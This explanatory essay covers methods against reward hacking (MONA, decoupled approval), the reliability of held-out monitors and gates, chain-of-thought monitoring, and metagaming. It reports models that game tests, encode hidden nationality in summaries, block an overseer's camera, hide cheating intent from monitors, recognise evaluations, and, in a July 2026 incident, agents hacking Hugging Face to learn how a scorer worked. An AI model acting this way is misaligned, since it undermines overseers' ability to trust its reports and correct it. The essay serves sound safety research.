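Suppose a model writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code that has to pass them. An overseer rates thorough tests at 0.8 and trivial ones at 0.6. The code passes half of the thorough tests, scoring 0.5, and all of the trivial ones, scoring 1. Ordinary training adds the two scores, so thorough tests get 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3, trivial tests get 0.6 + 1 = 1.6, and the model learns to write trivial tests. Under MONA, the code's score doesn't count towards the reward for the tests, so the model learns to write thorough ones. This works even if the overseer doesn't know why trivial tests would be useful later, as long as it rates them slightly lower.

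Farquhar and colleagues express the general result using the kind of causal diagram that Everitt and colleagues use for reward tampering. In ordinary training, the causal paths that create incentives run from each action through every later state and reward. Under MONA, these paths stop at the current step. The policy can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current action, but not by setting up a high rating for later.

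The change to the algorithm is small. Developers cut each recorded episode into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward, and run the usual policy-gradient update on those steps.

### Three places to cheat

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, two of which used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. In those two, both methods received the same ratings and differed only in how the ratings were credited to steps.

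In the first environment, the programming task, the model wrote ten tests for each of 649 training problems. A second copy of Gemini rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. The model then wrote code and was scored on how many of its own tests the code passed. After about 500 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning, the model repeated one trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested a list that was already sorted and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA got lower scores during training but did better on held-out tests written to a higher standard. The pattern held across ten random seeds for each method.

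The design favoured cheating in ordinary training because the rating for the tests counted only a tenth as much as the score for the code. With that weighting, in the numerical example, thorough tests would earn 0.58 and trivial ones 1.06.

In the second environment, the model handled invented loan applications. It first had to summarise an application without revealing the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. It then accepted or rejected the applicant using only the summary. The team built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while comparing income with expenses predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

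MONA's model reached about 0.4, and the model from ordinary training went higher. The monitor barely penalized either model, with average penalties below 0.002 on a scale up to 1. The model from ordinary training had learned to convey nationality through tone. In the invented data, English applicants were supposed to be rejected, and their summaries emphasized problems such as a missing credit history. The team confirmed this by swapping only the nationality in each application. Performance dropped sharply for the model from ordinary training and hardly changed for MONA's.

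In one run, the team accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so the model was rewarded for mentioning nationality, but it still hid the information in the tone. Farquhar and colleagues think Gemini already tended to avoid mentioning nationality, which shaped what it tried. The experiment is good evidence that a final reward can teach a model to pass hidden information to itself, but weaker evidence that the monitor's penalty caused the model to hide the information.

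The third environment is a small grid, called Camera Dropbox, where an agent pushes boxes into a hole. It gets a point for each box, but the designers want only one box in the hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. An agent that first pushes a box in front of the camera can then score twice. The approval came from a policy that already did the task as intended. The team's released data, as Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, summarises them, show the final behaviour of agents with neural-network policies:

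| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

Farquhar and colleagues also began MONA training with a policy that always cheated, and the policy unlearned the cheating. MONA therefore changed what training reinforced and didn't just keep the agent from finding the exploit.

They also tried a fourth environment, in which two agents bid against each other in repeated auctions. They expected ordinary training to produce collusion, but the agents only experimented with it and then went back to competing. The comparison was inconclusive because there was no stable exploit for MONA to prevent.

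### Approval from a learned overseer

The grid experiment gave MONA an overseer that knew the right behaviour perfectly. When the team added noise to the approval, an agent that looked only one step ahead did the intended task less reliably. Optimising over several steps helped it finish the task, but with a long enough horizon it learned to block the camera. Even with a lot of noise, an intermediate horizon gave good performance without cheating. When the team changed the grid so that blocking the camera took more boxes, longer horizons became safe. Developers of a real system wouldn't know how many steps the shortest exploit takes, so they would have to use a low estimate.

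Heath replaced the perfect overseer with two small classifiers trained on sampled behaviour. One estimated the probability that an action belonged to the intended behaviour, and the other estimated the probability that it belonged to the exploit. Heath used the difference between the two as approval. In the best run, the agent never blocked the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time.

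This is a pilot, and its safety result means little so far. The best run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most settings had a single run. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. Longer training might make the agent competent, or it might bring the exploit back.

### How much the overseer should foresee

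MONA works only if the overseer rates preparation for an exploit lower than honest work. On his podcast AXRP, Filan (2025) asked David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, what stops the model from writing trivial tests if the overseer checks only whether tests are correct, since a trivial test then earns as much as a thorough one. Lindner answered that training would then push the model neither way, and the tests it wrote would depend on its initial habits. He also thought the Gemini overseer had rated thorough tests slightly higher, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team hadn't run a version that rewarded correctness alone. Lindner considers the biased overseer a fair stand-in for a person, who would find ten identical tests odd without knowing what was wrong with them.

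Approval can also go wrong when it is based on what actually happens after an action, because this brings back the reward that MONA was supposed to remove. Farquhar and colleagues tried to improve approval in the loan task by giving each summary to a frozen copy of the model, letting the copy decide, and using the result as the rating. The tone of the summaries soon reflected nationality again, because the frozen model responded to it. The policy could coordinate with the copy even though it could no longer coordinate with its own later self.

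They therefore rank ways of producing approval by how much the approval depends on outcomes. The safest overseer asks whether an action would help if the overseer had to finish the task, but this rules out any plan that the overseer couldn't carry out. They prefer an overseer who judges how useful an action will be to the agent without seeing what happens next. A prediction market would give more foresight, but traders might notice that a loan summary leaks nationality and correctly predict a high score, and the overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it was going to do well. At the far end of the ranking, an overseer who plays out the whole episode and rates each step by the final reward recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

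Filan raised a related objection from a 2020 essay by Richard Ngo. Suppose a model is writing a book, and an overseer reads the first paragraph and imagines how the rest will turn out. If the overseer foresees a bestseller but doesn't realise that it will be propaganda, they will rate the first paragraph highly, which rewards the model for a multi-step exploit. Lindner agreed that such a policy could be optimal under MONA, but thought training was much less likely to find it. Filan wasn't convinced, because training could get there gradually if each small move towards the bad outcome earned slightly more approval.

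According to Filan, the danger arises when an overseer foresees a plan's payoff but doesn't understand how it comes about. An overseer who understands both won't reward the preparation, and neither will one who doesn't foresee the payoff. Lindner thought this partial foresight would be rare when people think a plan through, but Filan gave a case that seems fairly common. An agent might propose to set up a company or run a program whose workings are opaque. The overseer can tell that the company or program will pursue its stated target effectively, but not what it will do along the way.

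### What still gets through

Splitting the rating into parts shows what each method leaves alone. If V is an action's true value, e is the overseer's honest mistake about it, and c is the amount added by tampering, then

rating received = V + e + c.

Decoupling removes c on average but leaves e. A flattering answer that the overseer sincerely prefers is still reinforced, because rating it separately from the action taken doesn't improve the overseer's judgment. MONA doesn't prevent this either, because the flattery works in a single step. In the programming task, models sometimes wrote code that recognised each test input and printed the expected output. Farquhar and colleagues discouraged this by penalising code length. They argue that single-step exploits are easier to notice, and that MONA reduces a hard problem to a more manageable one.

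The proof for decoupled approval also assumes that tampering adds the same amount to every rating. This assumption fails if, for example, an assistant persuades its user that one brand is excellent, because that raises the ratings only of actions that recommend the brand. In the two-action example, suppose pressing adds 10 only when pressing is the rated action. Work is then always rated 1. If the policy presses with probability p, pressing gets an average rating of 10p, which exceeds 1 when p is above 10 per cent. Below 10 per cent, training still makes pressing rarer. Without decoupling, pressing would be rated 10 every time, however rarely the policy pressed.

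Uesato and colleagues suspect that their guarantee can be extended to cases like this if such actions are rare enough at each step, but they haven't proved it. They consider their assumption too strong for many real settings. For example, if tampering replaces every rating with the same constant, the policy can't learn anything from the ratings.

MONA does not guarantee that the policy will avoid multi-step exploits. The first step of an exploit may look good for unrelated reasons, and the policy may then learn to take advantage of the resulting situation. Farquhar and colleagues think this is much less dangerous than training that searches for exploits, and unlikely in complicated settings. A model might also pursue an exploit because of a disposition it acquired elsewhere, and removing the incentive in this stage of training wouldn't necessarily change that disposition.

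### The price in performance and oversight

Compared with secure rewards, decoupled approval lowered the return in the apple task from 14.8 to 13.7. The oversight it required is a bigger obstacle. The agents trained for roughly 100 million steps with a simulated overseer, and no person could rate that many actions. Uesato and colleagues cite other work in which approval-based agents learned simple games from less than 15 minutes of human feedback, so the number of ratings could be far smaller. But decoupling makes each rating harder to give, because the overseer has to judge an action that the agent may never take, and can't watch what it leads to.

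MONA also needs a judgement at every step, so an overseer who can recognise a good result but can't tell which early steps lead to it is of little use. Developers must also keep each step small enough to evaluate, since an agent that can do serious damage in one step can exploit the overseer in one step. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that developers could use elaborate approval processes, even a research project on a single decision, because the ratings can be prepared offline.

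MONA loses performance by missing good plans that the overseer doesn't understand, but it can still do better than imitation. If the approval measures how well an expert would do after taking over from the agent, the resulting policy gets at least as much reward as the expert, because at each step it picks the action from which the expert would do best. Lindner compared this to supervising research, where he often recognises that a student's proposal is excellent although he wouldn't have thought of it himself.

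Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could have found AlphaGo's "move 37", which baffled experts in its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol and turned out to be brilliant. Filan, who follows computer Go, was less sure, because strong players took the move seriously once they saw it, so an expert overseer might have approved of it. He proposed measuring directly how much performance is lost under MONA, by training a Go program on the approval of a program that plays like a good amateur and seeing how far it could surpass its overseer.

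In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems then available. They thought developers could probably still detect and correct exploits before they caused catastrophic harm, and recommended trying better monitoring first. They made an exception for safety properties where even a low rate of disguised failures would be unacceptable and developers don't trust their monitor to catch them all.

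## Whether a score kept out of training stays reliable

Farquhar and colleagues recommended trying better monitoring before MONA, but a monitor is only useful if training hasn't taught the policy to evade it. The simplest way to prevent this is never to train on the monitor's outputs, so Cundy and Gleave advise developers to keep a monitor out of training.

Developers still act on the results, though. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, Gleave separates a one-off check of the finished model from checks that influence whether a run continues or which settings it uses. That gives three ways to use a held-out check:

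- As a *final test*, it runs once on the finished model, and developers either release the model or don't.
- As a *gate*, it sends developers back to train another model whenever one fails.
- As a *design guide*, it helps them choose the data, settings or training method for the next run.

When developers use a held-out score to accept or reject models, or to guide how they design training, they reintroduce some optimization pressure on the score, because its mistakes affect which model they end up with. Gleave compares the result to researchers overfitting to a test set.

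### What a pass is worth

Suppose a check passes every good model and 10 per cent of bad ones. If half of all training runs produce a bad model, then out of 100 models, 50 good ones and 5 bad ones pass, so 9 per cent of the models that pass are bad. If 95 per cent of runs produce a bad model, 5 good ones and 9.5 bad ones pass, so 66 per cent of the models that pass are bad.

The chance that a passing model is bad doesn't depend on how many runs failed first, provided the runs are independent and the proportion of bad models stays the same. Extra attempts increase the opportunities for good and bad models to pass the gate by the same proportion.

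Training on the check raises its miss rate, as it did for the tampering detector in Uesato and colleagues' apple task.

| Runs that produce a bad model | Bad models the check misses | Average runs until one passes | Passing models that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 1.8 | 9% |
| 50% | 100% | 1.0 | 50% |
| 95% | 10% | 6.9 | 66% |
| 95% | 50% | 1.9 | 90% |
| 95% | 100% | 1.0 | 95% |

Models pass much sooner in the fourth row than in the third, so developers who counted only passes would mistake damage to the check for an improvement in their training.

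*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (MacDermott, March 2025) makes this argument with a less accurate check. In its example, only 10 per cent of training ideas produce an aligned model, meaning one whose aims match its developers'. The check passes 90 per cent of aligned models and 10 per cent of misaligned ones. Accepting only models that pass raises the chance that the accepted model is aligned from 10 to 50 per cent.

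MacDermott also assumes that any misaligned model that fails could pass after a small change to its parameters. If developers change the training objective to penalise failure, he expects training to make that small change and leave the model misaligned, so the chance of alignment would stay at about 10 per cent. He admits that this half of the argument is intuition, since nobody can be sure which path training would take.

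He illustrates the difference with two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice stops strangers and asks them to translate a sentence, and the first to succeed does speak French. Bob uses the same test but announces the sentence and the prize on a poster, so the first passer-by can look up the translation and collect the money, whether or not they speak French.

MacDermott was responding to the view that developers who detect misalignment must either pause AI development or train against the detector. He concedes that a gate achieves little if aligned models are very rare and the check is weak. If 1 per cent of models are aligned and they pass only twice as often as the others, an accepted model has a 2 per cent chance of being aligned. Several independent checks would help more. In his main example, requiring a model to pass two such checks would raise the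 chance of alignment from 50 to 90 per cent, but only if the checks miss different models.

### When every attempt fails for the same reason

Training runs at one company share code, data and staff, so their failures are unlikely to be independent. A commenter under MacDermott's post expected either many alignment ideas to work or almost none. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, makes a similar point. Each failure should lower developers' estimate of how often their methods produce an aligned model.

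This changes how likely a model that passes a gate is to be bad. The check described earlier passes every good model and misses 10 per cent of bad ones. If developers think it equally likely that half of their runs are bad or that 95 per cent are, and the first model passes, it has a 21 per cent chance of being bad. Under the same assumption, if five models fail and the sixth passes, the sixth has a 58 per cent chance of being bad, because five failures in a row make it much more likely that 95 per cent of runs are bad.

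If none of the available training methods works, developers who keep retraining will still eventually get a bad model past the gate. If the gate misses 10 per cent of bad models, this takes ten runs on average. Developers who use a gate therefore need to decide in advance how many failures would make them stop and rethink the method.

### The case for training on the check anyway

*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* also disputes MacDermott's claim that training on a check is doomed. The odds that an accepted model is aligned are

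odds before the check × (pass rate of aligned models / pass rate of misaligned models).

Training on the check usually reduces the ratio in brackets, but it may also raise the share of models that are aligned. In MacDermott's example, the starting odds are 1 to 9 and the ratio is 9, so an accepted model has even odds of being aligned. Suppose training on the check makes every model pass, which reduces the ratio to 1, but raises the share of aligned models from 10 to 60 per cent. An accepted model is then aligned 60 per cent of the time. Training on a check could therefore be worthwhile, though the example doesn't show that it usually is. Developers who did it would also no longer be able to use the check to find out whether the training had worked.

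Timing may matter, because a weak model early in training may be unable to fake a good result. Rewarding good results at that stage could shape its values before it learns to fake them. The reply compares this to tests of character that work on children but fail on adults. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a later post, likewise argues that training on proxies for desired behaviour can help produce it.

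Developers also have a financial reason to train on the check, because discarding runs is expensive. In MacDermott's example only 18 per cent of models pass, so developers need between five and six runs on average to get one that does. If each run cost $10 billion, the reply's illustrative figure, an accepted model would cost about $56 billion. A company that can afford only one run may care more about improving that run than about measuring it accurately.

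Training on a bad proxy can do more harm than just making the proxy unreliable as a check. For example, developers might reward a model for confessing to few mistakes. A mostly honest model that makes small mistakes will admit some of them, while a dishonest one can deny everything, so the dishonest model passes more often. Accepting only models that pass would then make the accepted model less likely to be aligned.

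The reply recommends running a good check on models that developers intend to throw away, learning which training methods produce bad models, and dropping those methods. This could improve every later run, which discarding one model at a time can't do. It also means that developers use the check's results to design training.

### How design choices wear out a check

When developers use a check to guide design, they do the search that a training algorithm would otherwise do, by trying changes and keeping whatever scores well. MacDermott accepts that ordinary validation works this way, rather than by the pure resampling in his example. He says overfitting to a validation set is much less of a problem in practice than overfitting to training data, but gives no measurements.

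Even so, a few results can reveal a lot about a test. Someone could fill in 101 answer sheets for 1,000 yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, submit them all, reverse every sheet that scores below half, and then answer each question by a majority vote of the sheets. The combined answers would score about 60 per cent on this test and 50 per cent on new questions, because each sheet's score reveals a little about the right answers and the vote combines that information. The best single sheet would score about 54 per cent on the same test. Real versions of a model tend to make many of the same mistakes, so their scores differ less by chance than those of random answer sheets. This may be one reason why reused tests often stay more reliable than the example suggests.

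Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a way to reuse a test safely in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). Their algorithm, Thresholdout, stands between the developers and the held-out data:

1. Developers ask for a measurement, such as a model's error rate, and Thresholdout calculates it on both the training data and the held-out data.
2. If the two results differ by less than a threshold, with some random noise added to the comparison, developers see only the result from the training data.
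3. If they differ by more, developers see the held-out result with noise added, and Thresholdout deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, Thresholdout stops answering.

Most questions therefore reveal very little about the held-out cases. The formal guarantee is *differential privacy*, which here means that replacing one held-out case changes the probability of any sequence of answers by at most a factor of

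exp(2B/(σn)),

where B is the budget, σ sets the amount of noise and n is the number of held-out cases. With 10,000 cases, σ = 0.1 and a budget of 100, the factor is 1.22. Design choices that depend so little on any single case can't fit those cases closely. With 200 cases the factor is about 22,000, which guarantees nothing useful, so an audit built from a few hundred scenarios can't support that much reuse. Under a slightly weaker guarantee, doubling the number of cases allows four times the budget.

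Developers can also limit how much information they get back. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) points to related work that uses *description length*, the number of bits needed to record what an analysis found. If a gate reports only pass or fail, and developers stop at the first pass or after 15 failures, there are only 16 possible outcomes, or four bits. A report that lists every failed case reveals far more, although developers need that detail to fix the model.

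These guarantees cover luck in the choice of test cases, not a flaw in the scorer that applies to every case. If a lie detector misreads lies written in a particular style, it will make the same error on a new batch of conversations. MacDermott describes a low rate of overfitting for ordinary validation sets, but those sets usually come with correct answers, so this is only partly reassuring about detectors.

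Choosing among a few designs still puts far less pressure on such a flaw than training does. Picking the best of 20 designs makes any given outcome at most 20 times as likely, just as best-of-n does for replies. If one design in 10,000 produced a bad policy that the detector misclassifies, developers would pick such a policy at most 0.2 per cent of the time. But developers build each generation of models on the last. After five generations of choosing from 20, the limit is a factor of 3.2 million, which is too large to offer any protection.

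OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes using failures in this way. During limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, staff saw failures that the existing evaluations had missed. The company paused access, built new evaluations from the failures and improved the model's alignment before restoring limited access. Leaving a known fault in place would have been hard to justify, but a good result on the new evaluations is weaker evidence about the improved model than it would be about a model whose developers had never used them.

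*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, 2026) describes a longer version of this loop. Developers catch misbehaviour in deployment, turn it into an evaluation, and adjust training until results on that evaluation improve. If a model misbehaves only when nobody is monitoring it, developers never catch its failures, and the process may keep selecting for models like it.

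### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

Many current models write out step-by-step reasoning, a *chain of thought*, before they answer. A monitor can search this text for signs that the model intends to cheat. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found that such a monitor was very good at catching coding agents' attempts to subvert tests. They also found that penalising the reasoning could teach a model to hide its intent and keep cheating.

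Developers can use a model's reasoning as a held-out check only if they hide it from the graders that score answers during training. Otherwise a grader may score an answer higher because the reasoning beside it looks innocent. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning under which automated graders shouldn't be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines set out what developers should do, so they aren't independent evidence of what happened in any particular run.

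Developers can easily break this separation by accident. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, criticises Anthropic for doing this more than once. It adds that Anthropic's risk report didn't rely much on reading its models' reasoning, so preserving that reasoning wasn't a top priority for the company. Such an accident would do more damage at a company whose safety case depended on the reasoning.

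Hiding the reasoning from graders may also not be enough to keep it informative. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with GPT-6 Astra, that model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It has more control over the content of its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, and the company found no sign of hidden messages in the reasoning. It concludes that auditors need methods that don't depend on the chain of thought.

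The cause isn't clear. The same parameters produce the reasoning and the answer, so training that scores only answers can still change how a model reasons. Astra's design is another possible factor. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes experts' alarm at its reported use of looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more work without writing it out. The experts feared that other companies would extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning, though they didn't claim that it had necessarily made Astra harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs a forecasting non-profit, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard.

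A drop in monitorability also makes other safety results harder to interpret. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. OpenAI may be right to take this as evidence of better alignment, but a higher miss rate could produce the same result. If, hypothetically, a monitor caught 80 per cent of one model's misbehaviour and 40 per cent of another's, the second would get half as many flags for behaving equally badly. Developers therefore need to know the miss rate for each new model before they compare flag counts.

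According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), the company now measures monitorability during training as well as before deployment. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. These reviews are gates in the sense used above, so their value depends partly on how much developers change between attempts in response to the results.

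### A policy that recognises the test

A policy that has long-term objectives and expects to be checked, the kind Gleave worries about, could try to exploit even a check that developers use only once. Gleave thinks this would be hard, because the policy would know only part of the check's design and couldn't practise against it. If developers examined the policy's weights instead of its behaviour, the policy would have to influence its own training to change the result.

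Training on other tasks could make this easier. Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied *metagaming*, their term for a model reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor it, beyond anything in its task. They examined part of the reinforcement learning that produced OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. During this training, the share of alignment-test answers in which the model said it might be in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although none of the training tasks were alignment tests. The model may have learned a general habit of thinking about graders, because that habit earns reward on many tasks.

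The habit also depended on what the model was told the score would lead to. In one test, the researchers told the model that a score above a certain level would block its deployment, and its awareness of being evaluated rose over the course of training. It did not rise when they said that a score below that level would block deployment. This is some evidence that a model can take account of how a check will be used, even when the check has played no part in its training.

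In many of the alignment tests, misaligned behaviour stayed common or increased while metagaming rose, so the rise isn't evidence that the model had learned to pass. In a test of whether the model would falsify records, both fell between the end of this training and deployment, misaligned actions from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent of samples and visible metagaming from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model had become better behaved or had stopped writing its metagaming down. If it had stopped writing it down, the low rate of misaligned actions would be weak evidence of how the model behaves when it thinks nobody is checking.

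An incident in July 2026 raised the same concern outside a controlled experiment. After OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened. Their findings are in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the motive they reconstructed was to understand how the scorer of an evaluation called ExploitGym worked. Knowing this motive isn't enough to tell whether the agents' interest in the scorer reflected long-term objectives of the kind Gleave worries about or a habit picked up from other graded tasks.

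OpenAI's September guidelines recommend that developers track how often models recognise tests, and set levels of recognition that would block further progress. Like any other held-out check, this measurement needs to be kept out of training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that training against metagaming may only make it harder to detect, so they are using the metagaming that models still write down to validate other ways of detecting it.
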